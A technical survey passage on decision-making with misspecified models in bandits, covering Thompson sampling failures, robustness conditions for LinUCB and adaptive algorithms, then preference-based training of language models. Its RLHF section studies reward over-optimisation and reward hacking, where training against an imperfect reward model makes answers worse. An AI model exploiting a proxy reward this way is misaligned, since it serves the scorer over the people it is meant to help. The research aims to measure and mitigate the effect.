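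The uniform prior avoids this problem because it gives a usable posterior only after at least four rewards per arm, and four rewards are much less likely to fall so close together by chance. Honda and Takemura note that the Jeffreys prior performs well apart from these rare runs, so how much the problem matters depends on how bad an occasional severe failure would be.

### Two hypotheses, both false

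An example with two arms shows what changes when the class excludes the truth. Rewards have normal noise with standard deviation 1, and the agent considers only two hypotheses:

- Under H_A, arm A is worth 1 and arm B is worth 0.
- Under H_B, arm A is worth 0 and arm B is worth 1.

The agent picks A with the posterior probability of H_A. Its log odds are the logarithm of the probability of H_A divided by that of H_B. By Bayes' rule, a reward of r from arm A changes the log odds by

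−(r − 1)²/2 + r²/2 = r − 1/2

and the same reward from arm B changes them by 1/2 − r. If the true means are μ_A and μ_B, the expected change, or drift, is μ_A − 1/2 after a pull of A and 1/2 − μ_B after a pull of B.

| True means of A and B | Drift after A | Drift after B | Long-run behaviour | Average loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.9 | +0.1 | −0.4 | Settles on A or on B | 0.3 if A, 0 if B |
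| 0.4 and 0.2 | −0.1 | +0.3 | Never settles, picks A three quarters of the time | 0.05 |
| 0.6 and 0.2 | +0.1 | +0.3 | Settles on A | 0 |

With means of 0.6 and 0.9, each arm's rewards tend to support the hypothesis that led the agent to pick it. Suppose some lucky early rewards make H_A look likely. The agent then mostly picks A, whose mean of 0.6 is closer to 1 than to 0, so the log odds rise by 0.1 per round on average. The probability of picking B falls roughly as exp(−0.1t), fast enough that the agent may never pick B again. If it never does, it loses an average of 0.3 per round. H_A is badly wrong about B, but the agent no longer collects the data that would show this. Starting from even odds, the agent settles on A with a probability of about 17%, according to a continuous-time approximation.

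With means of 0.4 and 0.2, each arm's rewards undermine the hypothesis that recommends it. The more the agent picks A, the less it believes H_A, and the same is true of B and H_B. The log odds therefore keep returning towards the middle, and in the long run the average changes have to cancel. If f is the fraction of rounds in which the agent picks A, then

−0.1f + 0.3(1 − f) = 0

so f = 3/4. The agent picks the worse arm in the remaining quarter of the rounds, which costs 0.2 each time, or 0.05 per round on average.

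However, its belief often moves far from 75%. By the same kind of approximation, the agent is more than 99% sure of H_A in about a third of the rounds, even though H_A is false and the agent has unlimited data.

The misspecification level ε is 0.6 in both cases, and the expected loss is nearly the same, since a 17% chance of losing 0.3 per round averages about 0.05. But with means of 0.6 and 0.9, the entire long-run loss occurs in about one run in six, while with means of 0.4 and 0.2 there is a small loss in every run.

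Randomising does not prevent either outcome. A greedy agent that always acts on the more likely hypothesis would also pick A three quarters of the time in one case and could settle on the worse arm in the other. Thompson sampling randomises only among the models in its class, so once the posterior is narrow, nearly all draws lead to the same action. In Banerjee and Gopalan's linear example, the agent estimated θ at 0.69 with a standard error of 0.03, so it would pick the better arm only if it drew a θ below zero, which is 23 standard errors below its estimate.

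### Where beliefs go in general

The example follows from a more general result, which Berk proved in 1966. If someone learns from data they do not influence, and no hypothesis is true, their posterior concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth. Distance here is relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average amount by which the true distribution's log-likelihood exceeds the hypothesis's. In the example, it is half the squared error in arm A's mean. The true mean is 0.6, so the divergence is 0.4²/2 = 0.08 for H_A and 0.6²/2 = 0.18 for H_B. The difference of 0.10 is the drift in the table.

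An agent's actions affect the data it sees, and therefore which hypothesis is closest to that data. Economists describe where the agent's beliefs and actions can settle as a Berk–Nash equilibrium, a concept Esponda and Pouzo introduced in 2016. In this equilibrium, the agent believes only hypotheses that are closest, in KL divergence, to the data its actions produce, and each action it takes is optimal given those beliefs.

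With means of 0.6 and 0.9, always picking A and always picking B are both Berk–Nash equilibria. With means of 0.4 and 0.2, the only equilibrium is a mixture that picks A three quarters of the time, where both hypotheses fit the data equally well.

*Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017) works out the long-run behaviour of an agent that has two hypotheses, both wrong, and acts in continuous time to maximise expected discounted reward. The drift of its log odds is again the difference between the two KL divergences. The agent can become certain of a hypothesis only if the best action under that hypothesis produces either evidence for it or no evidence at all. If neither hypothesis meets this condition and the agent never prefers an uninformative action, its beliefs never converge.

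They also found that valuing information can make a misspecified agent do worse. Their example is a seller with three prices, which they label −1, 0 and 1:

| Price | Profit under one hypothesis | Profit under the other | True average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −3 | −1.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 1 | −3 | 1 | −1.3 |

Price 0 is actually the best, but both hypotheses predict the same profit from it, so choosing it gives no evidence about which one is true. An impatient seller eventually settles on it. A patient seller expects to gain from finding out which hypothesis is true, so it never chooses price 0. At price 1, the hypotheses predict profits of −3 and 1. The true profit is −1.3, which is closer to −3, so price −1 starts to look better. At price −1, the results make price 1 look better. The patient seller therefore experiments forever and earns 1 less per unit of time than the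 impatient one. If the class contained a correct hypothesis, a sufficiently patient agent would learn which action is best.

*Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) shows that when several hypotheses fit the data from an action equally well, an agent can settle on that action only if it is optimal under all of them.

With more than two hypotheses, behaviour can be less regular. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, proved that, whether or not behaviour settles down, beliefs eventually track the models closest to the data, given how often the agent has taken each action so far. Future actions therefore depend only on past action frequencies, apart from an error that vanishes over time, so a kind of differential equation describes long-run behaviour.

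In the example with means of 0.4 and 0.2, the agent keeps switching arms, but the share of pulls that each arm gets converges. Esponda and colleagues give an example with three actions in which even the shares do not converge. The agent wrongly believes that its actions have no effect on the outcomes it sees. Taking one action for long enough makes a different one look best, so the agent cycles through all three. Each phase is longer than the last because new data must outweigh everything the agent has already seen. An observer who watched only part of a phase could easily conclude that the agent had settled on one action.

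### Many hypotheses

In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai (2025) studied Thompson sampling with a finite set of hypotheses that excludes the true one. Dai defined a pseudo-truth set, which leaves out any hypothesis that fits worse than a single other hypothesis whatever action the agent takes, and proved that the posterior probability outside this set shrinks exponentially.

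In the two-arm example with means of 0.6 and 0.2, H_A fits both arms better, so the set contains only H_A and the agent settles on the better arm. With means of 0.6 and 0.9, or 0.4 and 0.2, each hypothesis fits one arm better, so the set contains both and the theorem does not determine what the agent will do.

The posterior can concentrate on a single hypothesis in the set only if no other fits better on the action that this hypothesis recommends. It may concentrate on different hypotheses in different runs, or keep shifting among several.

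Dai also simulated an agent that assumes the reward is a quadratic function of its action, for example revenue as a function of price. The true function was either two straight lines joined at a point or a quadratic with a narrow band of lower rewards. The most probable parameters did not converge to a single value, and several limits could coexist. Average regret stayed roughly constant instead of shrinking to zero, although Dai describes it as fairly robust compared with the correctly specified case.

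The theory is less reassuring than the simulations. Dai's regret theorem guarantees only that the average loss per round stays below some constant, which is true of any agent with bounded rewards.

### When the agent only approximates its posterior

For most complex models, the agent can't compute its posterior exactly, so it samples from an approximation. This can cause the same failures even if the model class contains the true model. Later data dilute the error from a wrong prior, but an approximation can introduce a new error in every round.

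Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) proved in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* that a small, constant approximation error can make regret grow in proportion to T. Their results cover a family of error measures that includes the KL divergence in both directions, each of which allows a different mistake.

A small error in approximating the posterior can make Thompson sampling explore too much. Suppose the exact posterior is certain that arm 1 is best, but the approximation gives arm 2 a 10% probability of being best. The divergence from the posterior to the approximation is only −log(0.9), or about 0.105. If the same error recurs in every round, the agent picks the worse arm 10% of the time forever.

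**Too little exploration.** Suppose the exact posterior gives the worse arm a 90% chance of being best, and the approximation rounds this up to 100%. The divergence in the other direction, from the approximation to the posterior, is again about 0.105. The agent then never tries the better arm. If the worse arm's rewards carry no information about which arm is better, the posterior stays at 90% and the approximation stays within the same error limit.

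Forced exploration fixes the second mistake. Phan and colleagues proved that picking an arm at random with a probability that falls slowly to zero, for example as 1/t, is enough. The random pulls make the exact posterior concentrate on the best arm, and an approximation whose divergence from the posterior stays bounded must then concentrate on that arm too. The approximation can be slow to do so. If the exact posterior gives the worse arm a one-in-a-million chance of being better, an approximation with a divergence of 1 can still pick that arm nearly 10% of the time. If the chance is one in a trillion, it can still pick that arm about 4% of the time.

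Forced exploration works for the divergence that variational inference, a common approximation method, is designed to minimise. Ensemble sampling, which replaces the posterior with a set of separately trained models, also meets the condition with high probability in simple bandits if the number of models grows as log T. But forced exploration can't correct an approximation that keeps giving the worse arm a fixed probability when the exact posterior is already right.

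Phan and colleagues simulated two arms worth 0.6 and 0.5, with a prior that wrongly favoured the worse arm. They multiplied the posterior's standard deviation by either 4.5 or 0.3 before each draw. Over 100 rounds, both changes led to more regret than exact Thompson sampling. Widening the posterior made the algorithm keep trying the worse arm too often, while narrowing it made the algorithm mostly stay with that arm.

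## When does a wrong model still give good decisions, and can the agent tell?

A wrong model gives good decisions if it ranks the best action first whatever data the agent collects. Its reward predictions can then be very inaccurate without making the decisions worse. But an agent usually can't confirm that its model has this property, because the action that would reveal a harmful error may be one an efficient learner rarely tries. Some methods limit the loss from model error without measuring the error, but their guarantees still allow a constant loss per round.

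### Wrong values, right ranking

In Banerjee and Gopalan's two-arm examples, arm 1 has a feature of 3 and arm 2 has a feature of 1, so any positive weight θ favours arm 1. For three pairs of true means, the table gives the value of θ that fits each arm alone. The least-squares estimate always lies between these two values. The last pair is the earlier example of failure.

| True means | θ from arm 1 alone | θ from arm 2 alone | ε | Gap between the arms | Agent's choice |
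|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 3 | 6.67 | 3 | 2.75 | 17 | Arm 1 (right) |
| 20 and 18 | 6.67 | 18 | 8.5 | 2 | Arm 1 (right) |
| 2 and 3 | 0.67 | 3 | 1.75 | 1 | Arm 1 (wrong) |

When arm 1 has a mean reward of 20 and arm 2 has a mean of 18, an agent that has tried only arm 2 predicts a reward of 54 from arm 1, which is 34 too high. An agent that has tried only arm 1 predicts 6.67 from arm 2, which is 11.33 too low. Both agents correctly choose arm 1. A large error relative to the gap therefore does not always lead to bad choices, since the error ε is more than four times the gap in this example but less than twice the gap in the example that fails.

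Banerjee and Gopalan define the robust observation region as the set of true means for which least squares ranks the best arm first under every possible mixture of data. If two arms have features 3 and 1 and both means are positive, the problem belongs to the region exactly when arm 1 is better.

With d features, one can test in a finite number of steps whether a problem is in the region. For every set of d arms with linearly independent features, one computes the weights that reproduce those arms' true means exactly and checks which of all the arms these weights rank first. The problem is in the region if this is always the best arm. Checking these sets is enough because every least-squares fit is a weighted average of the exact solutions, and if they all rank the same arm first, so does their average. With 20 arms and five features, there are at most 15,504 sets to check. Because the test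 requires the true means, an agent can't use it to predict its own success, though it can help explain that success afterwards.

Inside the region, ordinary algorithms work without correction for model error. Banerjee and Gopalan proved upper bounds on regret of order d√T for LinUCB and √T for ε-greedy. In round t, ε-greedy picks a random arm with probability 1/√t and the model's top choice otherwise. (The ε is this probability, not the model error.) In a million rounds, it makes about 2,000 random choices. With two arms whose means are 20 and 18, about half of these choices pick the worse arm and lose 2 each, for a total regret of about 2,000, or 0.002 per round. The proofs require the true means to lie strictly inside the region, so that noise in the observed averages eventually stops affecting the ranking.

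The condition is stricter in contextual bandits, where the same weights must rank the best arm first in every context. For MDPs, Banerjee and Gopalan study an agent that fits action values backwards from the last step, using data from a fixed policy. Their condition is that if the optimal actions have the highest values at the next step, they must also have the highest fitted values at the current step. When this holds with some margin, the agent learns the optimal policy with high probability given enough data, however inaccurate its values are. Because a fixed policy collects the data, this result doesn't show that an exploring agent would find the optimal actions in an MDP.

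### Errors smaller than the gap

Another way to guarantee good decisions is to require the model's error to be small compared with Δ, the gap between the best action and the next best. With d features, least squares can enlarge an error of ε to about ε√d, so the best action should still rank first if ε√d is well below Δ. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits*, proved that this is the right threshold up to logarithmic factors. Total regret can stay at order d²/Δ with high probability, however long the agent runs, if the error is below the threshold, but above it there are problems that no algorithm can solve efficiently.

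Their algorithm's only change to LinUCB is that it adds a new observation to the regression only if the chosen arm's width u(x) is above a threshold of order Δ/√d. Model error can shift the prediction for an arm by at most about ε√n u(x), where n is the number of observations in the regression. In LinUCB n keeps growing, but here it stops at order d²/Δ² because each added observation reduces the uncertainty by at least some minimum amount. Once all the widths are below the threshold, the shift is at most of order ε√d, which is too small to change the ranking.

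The constants in the proof are far from practical. For 100 features and a gap Δ of 0.2, Δ/√d is 0.02, but the theorem requires ε to be below about 0.00003 when the noise has standard deviation 1 and the other constants take typical values. The algorithm also needs Δ as an input. Zhang and colleagues showed that an older method, SupLinUCB, achieves the same rate without it. SupLinUCB divides its observations into levels by their uncertainty and fits a separate regression at each level, so no single regression accumulates too many observations.

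A small error everywhere is more than an agent needs, since accuracy matters most near the best action. Liu, Yin and Wang (2023), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, allow the error at each action to be as large as a fraction ρ of that action's own gap. If ρ = 0.1, the model may be off by 0.05 for an action that is 0.5 worse than the best, but it must be exact for the best action. (A weaker version of the condition lets all the predictions be off by the same constant as well.)

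Under this condition, unmodified LinUCB has regret of order √T. The proof is short. If the agent loses r in a round, model error accounts for at most ρr of it. The rest is at most twice the width of the chosen arm's bound, as with a correct model, so

r ≤ 2 × width / (1 − ρ)

and the widths add up as usual.

But the proof works only for very small ρ. Liu and colleagues point out that 1/√(log T) is still 0.19 after a trillion rounds, but their condition also divides this by 8d, so the limit on ρ is about 0.002 with ten features. They conjecture that a different algorithm could handle any ρ below 1. LinUCB itself can succeed well beyond the proven limit. In Banerjee and Gopalan's example, ρ is about 0.22 with means of 20 and 3, and 5.7 with means of 20 and 18.

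### Why an efficient learner can miss its own error

All these conditions depend on quantities the agent does not know. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) proves that the agent cannot, in general, take the safer approach of detecting a harmful error and then no longer relying on the model. If an algorithm's regret is at most of order d√T on every truly linear problem, then its regret grows in proportion to T on some problem where a single arm deviates from linearity.

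The proof is a pigeonhole argument. Suppose a linear bandit has 1,001 arms, one worth 0.8 and the rest worth about 0, and an efficient agent has a regret of 1,600 over a million rounds. Each pull of an inferior arm loses about 0.8, so the agent has made about 2,000 such pulls. These are spread over 1,000 inferior arms, so at least one of those arms gets no more than about two pulls on average.

If the true mean of that neglected arm were 1 instead, it would be the best arm. The agent could notice the difference only by pulling the arm, and one or two noisy rewards are weak evidence. So the agent behaves as before with a probability that does not shrink as T grows, and when it does, it loses 0.2 in nearly every round, or about 200,000 in total. The argument doesn't depend on how the agent explores, so it applies to Thompson sampling as much as to optimism.

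The agent could protect itself by pulling every arm 100 times, but this would add about 80,000 to its regret, fifty times its regret on the linear problem. The agent is efficient on linear problems because it doesn't check each arm, which also leaves it vulnerable when one arm deviates from the linear model.

The hard case needs about √T arms, so the theorem does not mean that every agent with a fixed set of arms will do badly over many rounds. Over a trillion rounds, √T is a million, and a regret of 80,000 from checking 1,000 arms would be a small part of what the linear guarantee allows. The result matters most when there are too many arms to try, which is also when an agent most needs a model.

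### Testing the model before relying on it

If many arms deviate from linearity, a small sample is enough to reveal it. Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm, Robust Linear Bandit (RLB), runs one test and then commits itself:

1. It pulls each of d + 1 arms k times.
2. It fits the d weights to the first d arms and computes a confidence interval for the last arm's mean.
3. It computes a second interval from the last arm's own rewards.
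4. If the intervals overlap, it uses LinUCB from then on. Otherwise it ignores the features and uses UCB on the separate arms.

When the problem is linear, RLB nearly always keeps LinUCB's rate of d√T. When the problem is not linear, the test works if a fit to d arms usually mispredicts another arm by at least some amount l. The number of pulls k must then be roughly of order 1/l², and RLB falls back on UCB's rate of √(NT) for N arms. For a fraction β of the choices of d + 1 arms, however, the prediction happens to be good even though the model is wrong. Such a choice commits the agent to the wrong model permanently, so the regret bound still includes a term of order βT.

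The test is likely to miss a single deviating arm. With 1,000 arms and 20 features, RLB tries 21 arms, so it has a 2.1% chance of including the deviating one.

Ghosh and colleagues also tried RLB on search-ranking data from Yahoo, grouped into 500 arms with 50 features. A linear fit missed the arms' mean ratings by 0.15 on average and by up to 0.67, and the overall mean rating was 1.13. With 70 pulls per tested arm, RLB detected the poor fit after 3,570 rounds of testing and switched to UCB. With ten pulls, the intervals were so wide that they overlapped, so RLB stayed with LinUCB and had high regret.

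The test detects nonlinearity whether or not it is harmful. In the two-arm problem with means of 2 and 3, a model fit to arm 1 predicts 0.67 from arm 2, so the test would rightly reject it. But the test would also reject the model when the means are 20 and 3, where LinUCB does well. Giving up a useful model does little harm with two arms, but would do a lot with thousands.

### Adapting without measuring the error

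An agent can instead try several degrees of trust in its model and keep the one that brings the most reward. In *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021) run about log T copies of one algorithm for T rounds, or 13 copies for a million rounds. Each copy is tuned to a different guess of ε, from about 0.37 downwards. A second bandit algorithm treats the copies as arms and learns which to follow. The method never estimates ε, which Foster and colleagues say does not appear to be possible without knowing the true rewards.

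The copies explore by randomising. In the simplest version, with K actions, the agent picks an action that looks worse than the best by g with probability

1 / (K + γg)

and otherwise picks the action that looks best. With two actions, γ = 100 and an apparent gap of 0.5, it tries the worse-looking action about 2% of the time. A larger γ means more trust in the model. A copy tuned to a large error keeps γ low and continues to explore, which protects it from the confidence that misleads LinUCB.

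An agent that doesn't know ε can have regret with the same main terms as one that does, including the linear term ε√d T. Here ε can be the worst error among the available actions in each round, averaged over the rounds, so a model that is badly wrong only in rare situations weakens the guarantee less.

Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*, monitor the reward itself. Their example shows why this can work. Before each choice, the agent sees a number x between 0 and 1. Arm 1 is worth 1 if x is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and arm 2 is always worth 0.5. The agent works in epochs, each twice as long as the last. At the start of each epoch, it uses the previous epoch's data to fit each arm's reward as a linear function of x.

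Suppose the agent has just chosen arm 1 for every x. The best line for arm 1 is then 1.5x − 0.25, which correctly crosses 0.5 at x = 0.5, so the agent chooses correctly throughout the next epoch. In that epoch, all its data on arm 1 come from x above 0.5, where the reward is always 1. The best line for those data is flat at 1, so in the following epoch the agent chooses arm 1 everywhere and loses 0.25 per round on average. It now has data on arm 1 for every x again, and the cycle repeats. This calculation ignores random exploration, but regret also swung between very low and very high in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' simulations, which included it.

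Safe-FALCON, an algorithm from Krishnamurthy and colleagues, regularly compares its total reward with a lower limit based on its earlier epochs. If the reward falls below the limit, the agent permanently returns to the earlier policy with the highest lower confidence bound on its average reward. This choice is pessimistic, but it does not require a correct model class because the bounds come directly from the rewards in each epoch. In the simulation, Safe-FALCON detected the problem after the twelfth epoch, and its regret per round stopped rising. The agent also stopped learning, and the researchers suggest continuing to experiment after the switch as an improvement.

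A fall in reward is evidence of harm, which makes this test more relevant to decisions than a test of linearity. But the test can miss an error that has reduced reward by the same amount from the beginning. The theorem only limits the loss from misspecification to order ε√K per round. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also constructed problems where any algorithm that chooses its policies through the model class loses at that rate.

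Other methods reach similar limits. Zhang and colleagues credit Takemura and colleagues (2021) with showing that SupLinUCB does not require a known ε. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) extends such guarantees to contexts that follow a Markov chain, where knowing ε again removes only a factor of log T.

| Method | When the guarantee applies | Part of the regret bound that grows linearly, up to logarithms |
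|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues' RLB | Rewards are linear, or most sets of arms reveal the error | None if linear, otherwise order βT |
| Foster and colleagues' set of copies | Any sequence of contexts fixed in advance | ε√d T |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues' Safe-FALCON | K arms, with contexts from a fixed distribution | ε√K T |
| SupLinUCB | Linear contextual bandits | ε√d T |
| *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* | Contexts from a Markov chain | ε√d T |

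A more flexible model class does not remove the linear term either. Gaussian processes can represent a wide range of smooth reward functions, but according to Liu and colleagues, Bogunovic and Krause (2021) proved that a loss of order εT is unavoidable in the worst case when they are misspecified. For example, the reward might have a very narrow peak of height ε somewhere in a continuous set of actions. The smooth model is never wrong by more than ε, but it contains no information about where the peak is.

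In some recent work, the algorithm creates part of the model error, so it can bound that part. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* replaces the original problem with a simpler one and tracks the resulting error. *An Improved Algorithm for Adversarial Linear Contextual Bandits via Reduction* (2025) similarly converts a harder problem into a linear bandit with a known misspecification level ε. These bounds don't cover errors in how the model describes the environment.

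### Certifying the best arm

Adapting to an unknown error is harder when the agent has to certify its answer. *Dealing With Misspecification In Fixed-Confidence Linear Top-m Identification* (Réda, Tirinzoni and Degenne, 2021) studies an agent that samples until it can name the m best arms with, for example, at most a 5% chance of error. If the agent must meet this standard on every problem with a model error up to ε, it has to rule out every such problem where the m best arms are different. This holds even when the true problem is perfectly linear, so the agent can't finish sooner on problems that are closer to linear. Once the allowed model error exceeds a certain limit, which is at most the difference between the highest and lowest means, the features save no samples.

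This does not contradict the regret results. An agent that minimises regret may follow a model without ever finding out whether the model works, and accept a linear loss if it doesn't.

Zhu, Katz-Samuels and Nowak (2022), in *Near Instance Optimal Model Selection for Pure Exploration Linear Bandits*, give a simple example of why an agent may not be able to tell whether a wrong model is good enough. Each of D arms has its own feature, and the agent hopes the first few features are enough. In one problem, arm 1 is worth 1 and the others nothing. In another, the last arm is worth 2. A model without the last feature recommends arm 1 in both cases and fits the first few arms perfectly. Zhu and colleagues' algorithm starts to recommend a good arm after about as many samples as the smallest adequate model needs, but it can't detect when it has reached that point. Their extension to misspecified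 models, restated in *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), has the same limitation in its fixed-confidence version.

If the agent knows a limit L on the model's error, it can use the features safely. The algorithm in *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* adds L√d to its confidence radius, and its bound on the number of rounds then matches the one for a perfectly linear problem.

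Réda and colleagues' experiments show that the reliability of a method that assumes linearity depends on the size of the model's error. In a simulation with ten arms, they raised the mean of one arm by 5, and the linear method then gave the wrong answer 96% of the time, although its target error rate was 5%. On data about epilepsy drugs, the linear model's error was about 0.02 and the gap that mattered was 0.062. The linear method worked well there and needed about a tenth as many samples as a method without features. On music recommendations, the error was 0.206 and the gap was 0.022, so the linear method's guarantee no longer held, and the method without features was very slow.

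Réda and colleagues' algorithm, MISLID, takes a limit on the error as an input. It chooses which arms to sample by estimating how well each would distinguish the current answer from the closest alternative, and it adds an optimistic bonus to these estimates. In a test with 15 arms and an error of 1, a version without the bonus was significantly faster than either of two optimistic versions. They suspect that other parts of the algorithm already make it cautious enough.

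This is limited evidence against optimism, because the bonus concerns how informative an arm is rather than its reward, and the test did not include a correctly specified problem for comparison. In theory, removing the bonus doesn't affect the limit on wrong answers, which comes from the stopping rule, but it does remove the proof of how quickly the algorithm stops.

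## What does training language models on human preferences show?

Optimism and pessimism are both useful when developers train language models on human preferences. Pessimism helps when the set of human judgements is fixed, because the model tends to exploit errors in its estimate of what people like. If people can judge new answers, optimism can steer the model towards answers worth judging. Developers can use one training objective for both cases by changing the sign of a single term. Most of the guarantees assume that some reward function in the model class correctly describes people's preferences.

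### From comparisons to rewards

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model, usually a neural network, to many of these comparisons. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly. In bandit terms, the prompt is the context, each possible answer is an arm and the language model is the policy.

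The usual assumption about how people choose is the Bradley–Terry model. A person prefers answer y to answer y′ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y)))

where r is the reward. An advantage of 1 gives a probability of 73%. Only differences in reward matter, so comparisons reveal nothing about its absolute level.

Most methods then look for the policy π that maximises

average reward − w × KL(π, π_ref)

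where π_ref is the language model before this stage of training and w sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it.

### Over-optimisation

The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for people's preferences, and training a language model too hard to maximise its score can make the answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, instead of paid human labellers, to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels and then optimised against the proxies. One method was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

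The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

d(a − bd) for best-of-n, and d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores.

Selecting on noisy scores, as in the optimizer's curse, does not fully explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. The gold score then rises half as much as the proxy score, on average, and never falls. Gao and colleagues concluded that the errors must have a different distribution or a different cause.

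Later work found the same pattern in other methods. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, reports that over-optimisation can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' second formula also fits methods with no separate reward model. Correcting for a bias towards long answers did not eliminate over-optimisation.

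*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports the most recent measurements of the effect of data quantity. The study used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. It varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a straight-line function of √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for log M and 57.1% for M. The first two fit almost equally well, so the firmer finding is that extra comparisons bring sharply diminishing returns.

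Their theory treats the rewards of different answers as independent normal draws. The best that any training method can do is to pick the best answer it has data on, and the best of m normal draws is only about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean. If every answer could suit every prompt, the gain is at most

√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2M)))

standard deviations, where K is the KL divergence the developer allows. With K large, raising M from 600 to 300,000 raises this limit from 3.8 to 5.2. The theory explains the ceiling but not the fall, because the proxy in its proof is the correct posterior mean. Optimising harder against a correct posterior mean can't lower the expected reward.

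### Pessimism with a fixed set of comparisons

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives an example of a bandit with four actions where pessimism helps. A greedy agent, which fits the rewards by maximum likelihood and picks the action with the highest estimate, loses at least 0.1 on average however many comparisons it has. A pessimistic agent's loss shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

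Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic agent keeps an ellipsoid of plausible weights, much like LinUCB's, and scores each policy by its lowest predicted reward under any of these weights. The ellipsoid depends on the differences between the features of the compared answers. Suppose two answers have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives information about only the second weight, so a lower bound on either answer's total reward could be arbitrarily low. But the first weight adds the same amount to both rewards, so it can't affect the choice. They therefore bound each policy's reward relative to a baseline, such as the most common feature vector in the data.

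This method is not practical for a large neural network. One substitute is to use an ensemble of reward models and give lower scores to answers on which they disagree. Aouad and colleagues cite work by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation, although Eisenstein and colleagues write in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". As with other ensembles, disagreement can't reveal an error that all the models share.

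### Is the KL penalty pessimistic enough?

Zhu and colleagues see the KL penalty as another practical form of pessimism, since it keeps the language model near answers that the data cover. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty only acted like stopping training early. The gold score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without it, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

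Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, proved that the KL penalty is too weak. The policy that maximises the penalised reward makes each answer's probability proportional to

π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/w)

so a modest overestimate can make a very rare answer common. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and w = 0.05, the exponential factor can reach 485 million. Huang and colleagues add a penalty on the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the new policy's answers, which is equivalent to the χ² divergence. No answer can then become more than roughly 1 + 1/w = 21 times as common as before.

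The example has four possible answers to one prompt. A safe answer is worth 0.5 and has a probability of 1/2 under π_ref. Two rare answers each have a probability of 1/(2n), and the remaining answer is worth 0. One rare answer is worth 1 and the other 0. The reward class includes both ways of assigning these two values, so it contains the true reward function. With n = 1,000 comparisons, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data. The fitted reward may then favour the wrong rare answer. The table shows what happens in that case.

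| Penalty | w | Probability of the worthless rare answer | Probability of the safe answer | Loss compared with the safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.05 | 96% | 4% | 0.48 |
| KL, near its best setting | 0.15 | 3% | 94% | 0.03 |
| χ² and KL | 0.05 | 0.5% | 99% | 0.003 |

A stronger KL penalty protects against the rare answer, but it also keeps the policy closer to π_ref, which often gives the worthless fourth answer.

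Huang and colleagues' algorithm, χPO, is a small change to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that needs no separate reward model. DPO inverts the formula for the best policy to get an answer's implied reward, w log z, where z = π(y)/π_ref(y). It then adjusts the language model until these rewards fit the comparisons. χPO replaces w log z with w(z + log z).

With n comparisons, χPO's loss relative to any policy is at most of order √(C/n), where C measures how well the data cover that policy. Like PEVI, it needs the data to cover only one good policy well. The bound leaves out large factors, including exp(2R), where R is the range of the rewards. For R = 5, this factor is about 22,000. Huang and colleagues also assume that the policy class contains the best policy under their penalty, which is equivalent to assuming a correct reward class.

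### Optimism when people can judge new answers

In online RLHF, people compare answers written by the current language model. If the model almost never writes a certain kind of good answer, people rarely see one to prefer, and the model can settle on something worse, as a greedy bandit agent does. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) adds an optimistic term to DPO to encourage unfamiliar answers. The paper presents this as the first practical method for online RLHF with a proven guarantee for general model classes.

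The guarantee covers problems in which each action has a predictable effect on the state. Writing text qualifies because the next state is the text so far plus the next word or word fragment. The method still needs realizability, which means that the policy class must contain the best policy under the KL penalty.

### One term with two signs

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, use the same objective for both settings. Their method, VPO, chooses the reward function r that minimises

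misfit(r) − α V(r)

The misfit is the negative log-likelihood of the comparisons. V(r) is the highest penalised reward that any policy could achieve if r were true:

V(r) = max over π of [average of r under π − w × KL(π, π_ref)]

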